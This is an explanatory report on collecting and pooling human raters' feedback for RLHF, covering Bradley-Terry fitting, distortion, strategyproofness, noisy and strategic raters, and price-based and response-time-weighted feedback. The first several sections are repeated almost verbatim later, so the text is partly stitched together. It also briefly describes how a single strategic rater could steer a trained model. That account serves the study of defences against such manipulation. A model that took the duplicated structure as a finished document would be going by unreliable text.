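# Eliciting and combining truthful, weighted feedback from many raters of AI outputs

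## What raters do and what their pooled feedback should measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a large body of human writing. At that stage it will reproduce whatever the writing contains, including abuse and errors. Developers then hire people to judge the model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people favour. This report uses "rater" for the people whom published work calls annotators, labelers or evaluators.

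Human feedback is attractive because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one. But it is hard to combine, because raters want different things, care about them to different degrees, and have different reasons for the choices they make. A developer who wants to give some judgments more weight than others has to account for all these differences. Developers should also decide beforehand what the pooled feedback ought to measure, but often they don't.

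### From one comparison to a trained model

Take a user who writes that a landlord has kept their deposit and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a short list of steps; answer B is a longer reply that explains the law and sympathises. A rater reads both and clicks A. That task is a comparison, and the click is its label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. Raters judge outputs. The developer combines the judgments where several people have seen the same outputs. A reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, learns from the result. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. (Some methods, direct preference optimization among them, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.)

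Getting from a click to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. Write u(A) and u(B) for how much the rater values each answer. The difference u(A) − u(B) is her preference gap: its sign gives the direction of the preference and its size gives the strength. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supposes that she picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

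A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of clicking A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So an honest rater with a gap of 1 would still click B about 27 times in 100, and a single click doesn't show how strongly she feels.

To fit the reward model, the developer uses this formula in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard penalty for each comparison as the logarithm of 1 + e^−(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). If the reward model scores A and B equally, the penalty for a click on A is 0.69. Raising A one point above B reduces that penalty to 0.31, but the penalty for a click on B is then 1.31. Fitting finds the scores with the lowest total penalty. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the fitted gap is about 1, whether all 100 mildly prefer A or 73 love it and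 27 hate it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everybody's clicks.

The last step, training, tends to exaggerate preferences in the labels. Training raises the expected score while penalising drift from the original model. In the idealised solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the developer optimises for the score. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often and the reward model scores A one point higher. The trained model then gives A 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. A modest preference in the labels can therefore become near-uniform behaviour, and a small mistake in pooling can become a large one in the product.

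### Welfare, distortion and strategyproofness

Utilitarian welfare is the average, over everyone concerned, of how much they value the model's behaviour. With k raters whose utilities are u₁, …, u_k, it is (u₁ + … + u_k) / k. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the objective and states the assumption this requires, that the raters represent the population the developer wants to serve. Averaging also requires one person's 0.6 to mean roughly the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. Utilitarian welfare is one of several possible measures, and they can disagree. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first.

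Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it works from limited feedback. Suppose two raters value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while a third values A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. If each clicks their favourite, a majority vote returns A, with an average value of 0.43, although B would have given 0.63. The ratio of the best welfare to the welfare achieved is 1.46. But the same three clicks could have come from two raters who value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and a third who values A at 0 and B at 1. Then the ratio is 50. Distortion is the worst such ratio over all the utilities that could have produced the feedback, and a perfect rule scores 1. Gölz and colleagues, who brought the measure from voting theory to RLHF, show that Bradley-Terry noise makes the worst case milder. With this noise, raters who value two outputs almost equally pick each about half the time, so their weak preferences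 no longer add up to a large majority, though some loss remains under any rule.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging reported gaps is not strategyproof. Suppose three raters' gaps in favour of A are 2, 1 and −1. The average is 0.67, so A wins. If the third rater reports −4 instead, the average falls to −0.33 and B wins, which is what that rater wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues formally define a misreport as a pretended set of preferences, from which the rater's labels follow with the usual noise. A rule is strategyproof under this definition if honesty gives every rater at least as much expected utility as any pretence. They chose this definition so that a rater who spots and corrects a chance slip does not count as a manipulator. A looser standard, ε-strategyproofness, allows raters to gain up to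 ε by misreporting.

### Three kinds of rater

A rater who values A more than B may still click B by mistake, at random or strategically. The record looks the same in each case.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for honest raters who make random errors. With enough comparisons these errors cancel out, provided the rater has an underlying preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have none. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no opinion to report. For example, one rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 looked like preferences formed on the spot. In one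 of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

Noise does not always cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They read this as a bias towards permissiveness. The gap may instead come from random answers, which average 50 on a 0–100 scale and so would lower the mean on any prompt that consistent raters score well above 50. Either way, averaging more such answers does not fix the result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering these raters out gives a better reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF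 Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that a rater's labels shift with their state during the work, which would also make the error systematic.

Estimates of noise vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44% of comparisons are noisy in one public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and 47.77% in another, SHP. Part of the SHP figure probably reflects sincere disagreement and ambiguous prompts rather than raters' mistakes.

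## What raters do and what their pooled feedback should measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. At that stage it will reproduce whatever the writing contains, including abuse and errors. Developers then hire people to judge the model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people favour. Published work calls these people annotators, labelers or evaluators. Here, "rater" covers all of them.

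The method is attractive because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one. It is difficult because raters want different things, care about them to different degrees, and have different reasons for the ratings they give. A developer who wants to give some judgments more weight than others has to account for these differences. Developers also often leave open the prior question of what the pooled feedback should measure.

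### From one comparison to a trained model

Take a user who writes that a landlord has kept their deposit and asks what to do. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a short list of steps; answer B is a longer reply that explains the law and sympathises. A rater reads both and clicks A. That task is a comparison, and the click is its label. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. Raters judge outputs. The developer combines the judgments where several people have seen the same outputs. A reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, learns from the result. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. (Some methods, direct preference optimization among them, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.)

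Getting from a click to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. Write u(A) and u(B) for how much the rater values each answer. The difference u(A) − u(B) is her preference gap: its sign gives the direction of the preference and its size gives the strength. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supposes that she picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

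A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So an honest rater with a gap of 1 would still click B about 27 times in 100. A single click also doesn't record how strongly she feels.

To fit the reward model, the developer uses this formula in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard penalty for each comparison as the logarithm of 1 + e^−(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). If the reward model scores A and B equally, the penalty for a click on A is 0.69. Raising A's score one point above B's lowers that penalty to 0.31 but makes the penalty for a click on B 1.31. Fitting finds the scores with the lowest total penalty. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the fitted gap is about 1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards A or 73 love it and 27 hate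 it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everybody's clicks.

The last step, training the model on these scores, tends to exaggerate the preferences in the labels. Training raises the expected score while penalising drift from the original model. In the idealised solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score), where the developer chooses β and a larger β gives the score more weight relative to the penalty. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often and the reward model scores A one point higher. The trained model gives A 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. A modest preference in the labels can therefore become near-uniform behaviour, and a small mistake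 in pooling can become a large one in the product.

### Welfare, distortion and strategyproofness

Utilitarian welfare is the average, over everyone concerned, of how much they value the model's behaviour. With k raters it is (u₁ + … + u_k) / k, where uᵢ is how much rater i values it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this average as their objective in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and state that it requires the raters to represent the population the developer wants to serve. It also requires one person's 0.6 to mean roughly the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. Other welfare measures can rank answers differently. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours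 the first.

Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it works from limited feedback. Suppose two raters value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while a third values A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. If each clicks their favourite, a majority vote returns A, with welfare (mean value) of 0.43, when B would have given 0.63. The ratio of best to achieved welfare is 1.46. The same three clicks could also have come from two raters who value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and a third who values A at 0 and B at 1. Then the ratio is 50. Distortion is the worst such ratio over all the utilities that could have produced the feedback, so a perfect rule has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues, who adapted the measure from voting theory to RLHF, show that Bradley-Terry noise makes the worst case milder. With this noise, raters who hardly care split almost evenly, so their faint preferences no longer produce a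 solid majority. Some loss remains under any rule when each rater supplies only one comparison.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging reported gaps is not strategyproof. Suppose three raters' gaps in favour of A are 2, 1 and −1. The average is 0.67, so A wins. If the third rater reports −4 instead, the average falls to −0.33 and B wins, which that rater prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues formally define misreporting as labelling according to pretended preferences, with the usual noise. Under their definition, a rule is strategyproof if honesty gives every rater at least as much expected utility as any pretence. They define it this way so that correcting chance labelling errors doesn't count as manipulation. A looser standard, ε-strategyproofness, allows raters to gain up to ε by misreporting.

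### Three kinds of rater

A rater who values A more than B may still click B by mistake, at random or for tactical reasons, and the record looks the same in each case.

Honest raters make random errors, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for. Over enough comparisons these errors cancel out, if the rater has an underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they examined 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no opinion to report. For example, one rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 looked like preferences the rater had formed on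 the spot. In one of these, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

Averaging does not always cancel the noise in ratings. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret these results as a bias towards permissiveness, but random answering could also explain the lower scores. Random answers on a 0–100 scale average 50, so they would lower the mean on any prompt that steady raters place well above 50. In either case, averaging more such answers does not correct the result. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they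 don't yet know whether filtering these raters out gives a better reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that labels shift with a rater's state during the work, which would also make the error systematic.

Estimates of how much noise there is vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 1.44% of comparisons in the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and 47.77% in SHP, another public dataset. Sincere disagreement and ambiguous prompts probably account for part of the higher figure, since careless mistakes alone are unlikely to affect nearly half of comparisons. Noisy raters are a problem for schemes that weight feedback, because someone whose choice between A and B is unreliable may have even less to report about how much better A is.

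The second rater wants the fee for as little effort as possible. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this rater as attentive on some comparisons and choosing at random on the rest. The model does not assume bad intent, since exhaustion and lack of expertise produce the same behaviour. If the gap is 1 and a rater attends 60% of the time, the chance of a click on A drops from 73% to 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 64%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. If all raters were equally inattentive, the order of the answers would stay the same, but if one group is less attentive than another, its preferences lose weight even though nobody decided they should.

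Dealing with this rater is a problem of monitoring and payment. Monitoring is hard because a comparison between two answers, unlike a photograph of a cat, often has no correct label, so an odd label may be sincere. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the current system relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. Badly designed rewards can make matters worse. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a peer-grading scheme in which a student who gave every classmate 80% could earn a 96% accuracy score.

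The third rater pays attention and knows what they want, but reports something else to steer the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method a single such rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, had earlier judged strategic behaviour less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. Their argument is fair for a rater with one favourite answer but weaker for one who wants to promote a trait, such as a political slant, because a reward model that learns to score the trait highly will also do so in answers nobody has compared. The proof covers a worst case and does not show how often raters try this. Still, any scheme that lets raters claim extra weight gives this rater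 more power to steer the model, so the developer has to limit such claims and choose a combining rule that reduces their effect.

### What a rater's judgment is for

All of this assumes that an honest report states the rater's own preference. Coyne argues that developers use raters for at least three purposes, and that only some of them call for such a report.

On the *extension* account, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT here because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against a candidate rater if the two agreed less than 75% of the time. On the *evidence* account, raters supply information that the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community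 believes. Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants fits this account better, since it mostly let crowdworkers interpret the two terms for themselves. On the *authority* account, raters settle a question because of who they are. They act as a kind of small legislature, so the developer must pick them at random or as a representative sample and agree to be bound by the outcome.

The accounts lead to different hiring, different checks and a different idea of a good answer:

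| Account | What the rater should report | Whom to recruit | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designer would choose | People who share the designer's judgment | Designer's own labels; agreement among raters |
| Evidence of a fact | What they believe is true | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters |
| Evidence of community views | Their own view as part of a sample, or their reading of others' views | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Neither designer labels nor agreement |
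| Authority | What they want the system to do | A random or representative sample | Neither designer labels nor agreement |

"True preferences" are the right target only in the last row, and in the third row when the raters are themselves the sample. A rater's wishes have no bearing on whether a stated medication dose is correct, and if a company wants a neutral tone, a rater's fondness for exclamation marks is an error. The meaning of strength also depends on the question. It can only be confidence when raters judge the dose, but on a political question it is how much the rater cares. Whether people who care more should count for more is a moral question that cannot be settled by training a reward model. Utilitarian welfare and distortion both start from people's own utilities, so they are sensible yardsticks only where preferences are the target.

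Coyne assigns style to extension, medication doses to evidence of a fact, offensive lyrics to evidence of community views, and whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election to authority. The last assignment is debatable. Coyne grants that the question of who won has a factual answer, but treats whether the model should state it or decline as a decision for the public. Someone who thinks a model should always state settled facts would move that case into the evidence row.

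A developer mixes accounts of the raters' role in a harmful way by hiring raters for their agreement with the company and then presenting the results as the public's verdict. The developer avoids responsibility for the results while keeping control over them. Vague instructions cause a problem that is harder to notice. If raters are told only to prefer the "helpful" answer, one may apply company policy and another their own taste. Coyne suggests, without testing it, that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating questions will not reveal the difference. Coyne proposes a separate pipeline for each quality, with its own raters and instructions. This costs more and does not settle how to weigh the pipelines' results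 when they conflict.

### The designer's decisions, in order

Once the purpose is clear, the designer makes five decisions in order, because each one narrows the next. If a later decision turns out badly, the designer may have to start again.

1. **What to ask.** The designer can ask for a bare choice, which is ordinal feedback, or for a choice with its strength, which is cardinal. Wording belongs here too. "Would most people find this offensive?" and "Should the system be able to write this?" draw on different accounts.
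2. **How to limit it.** If a strong answer counts for more and costs nothing, a rater who wants influence has every reason to feel strongly about everything. A budget, meaning a fixed number of credits to spend across comparisons, or a cap on strong claims makes strength scarce.
3. **How to combine it.** Means, medians and majority votes can return different winners from the same reports. They also differ in how far one determined rater can move the result.
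4. **How to pay.** A flat fee per comparison pays best, by the hour, to someone who flips coins. A bonus for agreeing with other raters discourages coin-flipping but also penalises sincere dissent.
5. **When to ask again.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists two ways in which preference data go stale. Raters' labels change over time, which calls for calibration tasks and periodic audits. And training itself changes the model, until it produces answers unlike any that the raters compared, so the developer has to collect fresh comparisons on what the model now writes.

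## Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer

Choosing between two answers shows which one a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Strength matters because training produces one model for all prompts, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that such choices, called ordinal feedback, cannot always identify the best model when these trade-offs arise. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. This helped in their experiments, though the size of the improvement varied widely. It also relies on raters being able to put a reasonably stable number on a preference, which other research gives some reason to doubt.

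### Identical labels, opposite preferences

The theorem starts from a preference over whole models instead of single answers. One answer to a prompt is better than another if replacing the other with it, and changing nothing else, gives a better model. Training can reach only some models, roughly those close to the original, and the aim is to pick the best of them. Whitfill and Slocum show that no algorithm that receives only the winner of each comparison can always find the best one, whatever the preference and the set of reachable models.

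The proof uses two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives a correct medication dose where Model 2 gives a wrong one, while Model 2 writes the better cover letter. They answer all other prompts identically. One developer is building a medical assistant and another a writing tool. The table shows how much each developer values Model 1's answer over Model 2's. A negative number means the developer prefers Model 2's answer.

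| Developer | Medication dose | Cover letter | Total | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | +10 | −1 | +9 | Model 1 |
| Writing tool | +1 | −3 | −2 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer Model 1's dose and Model 2's letter, so their ordinal labels are identical. An algorithm given these labels returns the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they repeat the same two preferences.

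This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often ordinal methods choose badly. They have no difficulty when one reachable model is best on every prompt. To see whether trade-offs between prompts occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of these may have had odd labels, or the training may not have generalised to them, so they may not all be unavoidable trade-offs.

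### What choice frequencies can recover

The theorem assumes that labels are free of noise. Standard RLHF allows for noise and uses the Bradley-Terry model to infer preference gaps from how often raters choose each answer. A defender of ordinal feedback could therefore reply that the noise makes it possible to infer the preference strengths that individual labels omit.

Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons, one where the better answer fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one where it replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Almost everybody picks the corrected answer in both, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same gap in score. The model's predicted probabilities also level off as the gap grows. With a gap of 5, raters pick the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time, and with a gap of 10, they pick it 99.995% of the time. Telling these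 gaps apart takes several hundred labels on the same pair, but preference datasets typically have only one label per pair.

A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeats by pooling similar comparisons, but pooling only improves the estimate of how often people would choose each answer. The Bradley-Terry gap is large when people reliably agree with themselves and each other, and they can agree reliably about trivial flaws. This seems to be the strongest part of the objection, because it would hold even with unlimited data.

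Another of their arguments is less convincing. They found that the prices raters gave were distributed with a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve, and they count this against Bradley-Terry. But the model assumes logistic noise only around the gap for a particular pair of answers. It doesn't restrict how gaps vary between pairs, and the distribution they plotted mixes thousands of pairs.

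### Putting a price on the better answer

Economists call the most a person would pay for something their willingness to pay. In Whitfill and Slocum's labelling software, a rater puts the preferred answer on top and then types the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Some of the data came from a variant in which one reference improvement was worth 1 and raters valued everything else relative to it.

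The appeal of money is that its amounts add up. An improvement worth $5 should justify giving up four improvements worth $1 each, whereas nobody can say how many "slightly better" answers equal one "much better" answer. The reward model learns from these prices by minimising, for each comparison,

(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer − stated price)²

If one rater would pay $5 for an improvement and another would pay $1 for the same one, the fitted gap is 3, their average, whereas ordinal training would record two wins. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choosing the model with the highest average score under this objective always gives the most preferred reachable model, assuming that the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, that the prices are accurate, and that utility rises in proportion to money. They also give a version of DPO with the same squared penalty,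 called cardinal DPO (CDPO), which fits changes in the language model's own probabilities to the prices.

To test the idea, the researchers hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. The raters earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with each other. They said that adding a price made each item take roughly 6 to 10% longer. The public dataset is called CardinalPrefs.

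In one of several checks on the labels, Whitfill and Slocum found that a model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 55.92% less squared error than one trained on choices, so the prices are not pure noise. Some advantage was likely, since the model trained on choices had not learned from prices. The published examples are mixed evidence of the labels' quality. A more formal answer about nuclear families got a low price of 0.13, which seems sensible. A proper answer about data structures got a high price of 6.34 over one that consisted entirely of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so the rater may have been pricing a fault in the data handling.

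Raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them labelled. If this figure measures agreement on which answer they preferred, raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Raters who all shared the same underlying preference would agree 67% of the time if each reported it correctly about 79% of the time.

Raters stated prices but didn't pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that stated and real payments don't differ greatly, but the studies behind such comparisons usually concern ordinary goods, and a rater who wants to steer a model has a motive to exaggerate that a shopper lacks. A fixed budget would discourage exaggeration. The caption of the paper's opening figure describes prices "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts", but the instructions to raters mention no such limit and the conclusion leaves budgets to future work.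 The August 2025 version appears to be the only one, so this discrepancy remains unresolved.

The theory also covers one person's preference. Whitfill and Slocum say in a footnote that this person is the model developer, and that they are not trying to combine the wishes of different people. This fits the extension account, on which raters stand in for the designer, but the data still came from five people. To make their prices comparable, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. This doesn't change which model a single rater favours, because it multiplies all their values by a constant, but it affects how much each rater counts when their prices are combined. If one rater prices three improvements at $1, $1 and $10, and another prices them at 10 cents, 10 cents and $1, the division makes their reports identical. That is a good correction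 if the second rater gave lower prices because they are poorer, but not if they care less about the improvements.

### Results from training on prices

In the cleanest experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge the overall choice directly. An algorithm divided the weight between the two models. Experienced raters gave choices and prices on the three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. An algorithm succeeded if it put more than half the weight on a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other.

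In this setting, if each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO in effect counts wins, while CDPO adds up prices. Suppose there are three prompts, and a rater would pay $6 to get Model 1's answer instead of Model 2's on the first, but $1 and $2 to get Model 2's answer instead on the other two. DPO picks Model 2, which wins on two of the three prompts, while CDPO picks Model 1, which is ahead by $3 in total.

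CDPO succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The methods chose differently in only 48 cases, where CDPO succeeded 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Those shares add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as a success when the rater is indifferent. They imply 12 ties and 36 cases with a real preference, of which CDPO got 32 right and DPO got 4. So the prices were informative when the methods disagreed, but counting wins was usually good enough. The results are also subject to a selection effect, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

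The next experiment used full-scale training with simulated raters. A reward model scored pairs of answers from a public dataset. CDPO used the differences in score, DPO used only which answer scored higher, and both trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral-7B. CDPO ended with a 50% higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The advantage was largest on comparisons with large score gaps. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal feedback would be worth collecting even with a tenth as much data, though the step counts suggest a figure nearer a seventh. More importantly, the simulated strengths had no error, and the reward model that supplied them also graded the results, so the experiment is best read as an estimate of what perfect strengths would be worth.

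With the real prices in CardinalPrefs, the gains were much smaller:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer on held-out comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as an AI model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only comparisons that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only comparisons that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
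| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost 11 points on style and gained 2.4 on substance. Whitfill and Slocum think this shows the method working as intended, because style matters less, and the price-weighted row supports their view. Style might matter more to a company that sells a writing tool. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often, but that is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed.

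Both methods also scored close to chance on the simplest measure, and the results depended heavily on β, which in DPO controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At a β of 0.01, CDPO led 65% to 50% on held-out comparisons. At 0.25, both scored 34%, which is worse than guessing. CDPO did better on the weighted measures at every setting, but without error bars it is hard to say how large an advantage a developer should expect.

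### Rating scales and response times

Many developers already ask for strength more simply, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Such a scale would resolve the example of the two developers, since one would mark the dose as much better and the other would mark the letter. Somebody still has to decide how many slight improvements equal one large one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the ad hoc margins and scaling factors that current reward models use for this, and proposes ordinal regression instead, which estimates the cut-offs between labels along with the scores. For example, it might assign "slightly better" to score gaps between 0 and 1.5 and "much better" to larger gaps. This removes some guesswork, although the gaps still depend on an assumption about noise, as in Bradley-Terry.

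Graded labels can help even if they don't accurately measure how strongly raters prefer an answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer labels, including ties, reduce the statistical error in a reward model under a condition that generalises the usual assumption about clicks. This means the model can learn more from each label, but it doesn't resolve the objection about spelling and medical advice.

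Recording response times would require no extra effort from raters. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. A common explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for A or B accumulates with random noise until it reaches a threshold on one side. The preference gap sets the average speed at which evidence accumulates, so a large gap usually leads to a quick decision. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry when response times are ignored.

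Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters have a gap of 2 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of 4 in favour of B. The average is 0.4 in favour of B, but about 54% of clicks go to A, because the larger group already chooses A fairly reliably and the smaller group's stronger preference adds few clicks for B. Under the model, the smaller group also decides in about 37% less time on average. Echenique and colleagues therefore weight each choice by its response time, giving quicker choices more weight, so that the weighted choices average out to the true mean. They prove that this works even if each anonymous rater answers only once.

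The main proof requires all raters to share the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious. In tests on synthetic data and on people's choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, the method kept improving with more data, while a method that used only choices settled on a biased answer. When raters compare two long chatbot replies, however, they spend most of the time reading rather than deciding. The method hasn't yet been tested on such comparisons because, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, the standard datasets for training language models don't record response times. Raters who click at random to finish quickly would also appear to have the strongest preferences, although their answers deserve the least weight.

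*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within a group where the times should be comparable, usually the comparisons that one rater answered. Suppose a rater takes 20, 35 and 60 seconds over three comparisons. The method ranks the comparisons by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, with the fastest comparison first, and adds an item with a fixed gap of 0 at the bottom. The probability of a ranking is the chance of drawing its items in that order, when each draw picks from the remaining items with probability proportional to e^gap. With gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 0.50 × 0.51 × 0.62, or about 16%. With all three gaps equal to 1, it is about 9%. Training therefore spreads the gaps out in the order of the response times, and the 0 at the bottom pushes each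 chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's. If a group has only one comparison, the penalty is the same as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

On synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well. The real data were less kind. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged chatbot answers, with four judgments for every comparison. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, across 30 training runs:

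- Ranking comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. It matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer comparisons.
- Ranking by the raters' own labels, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Ranking by response time performed poorly, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in reasons and categories while the clock ran.

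Agreement among raters is the best of these signals, but it is also the furthest from what Whitfill and Slocum want to know. Four raters who all mildly prefer A agree perfectly, while two who love A and two who mildly prefer B don't. Agreement indicates how sure a developer can be about which answer raters prefer, which is valuable for a factual question, but it is a poor measure of how much they care. It also requires four judgments, whereas a stated strength requires one. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, so a better score doesn't establish that the model has learned the right gaps between answers. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring this by the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, but true gaps exist only in simulations.

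### Can raters repeat their own numbers?

The weak result for stated strength may mean that people are poor judges of how strongly they prefer an answer. Psychologists have long known that a person can choose A over B but put a higher number on B. Whitfill and Slocum's software prevents this contradiction by having raters rank the answers before they price the difference, but the price may still depend on what the rater happened to notice.

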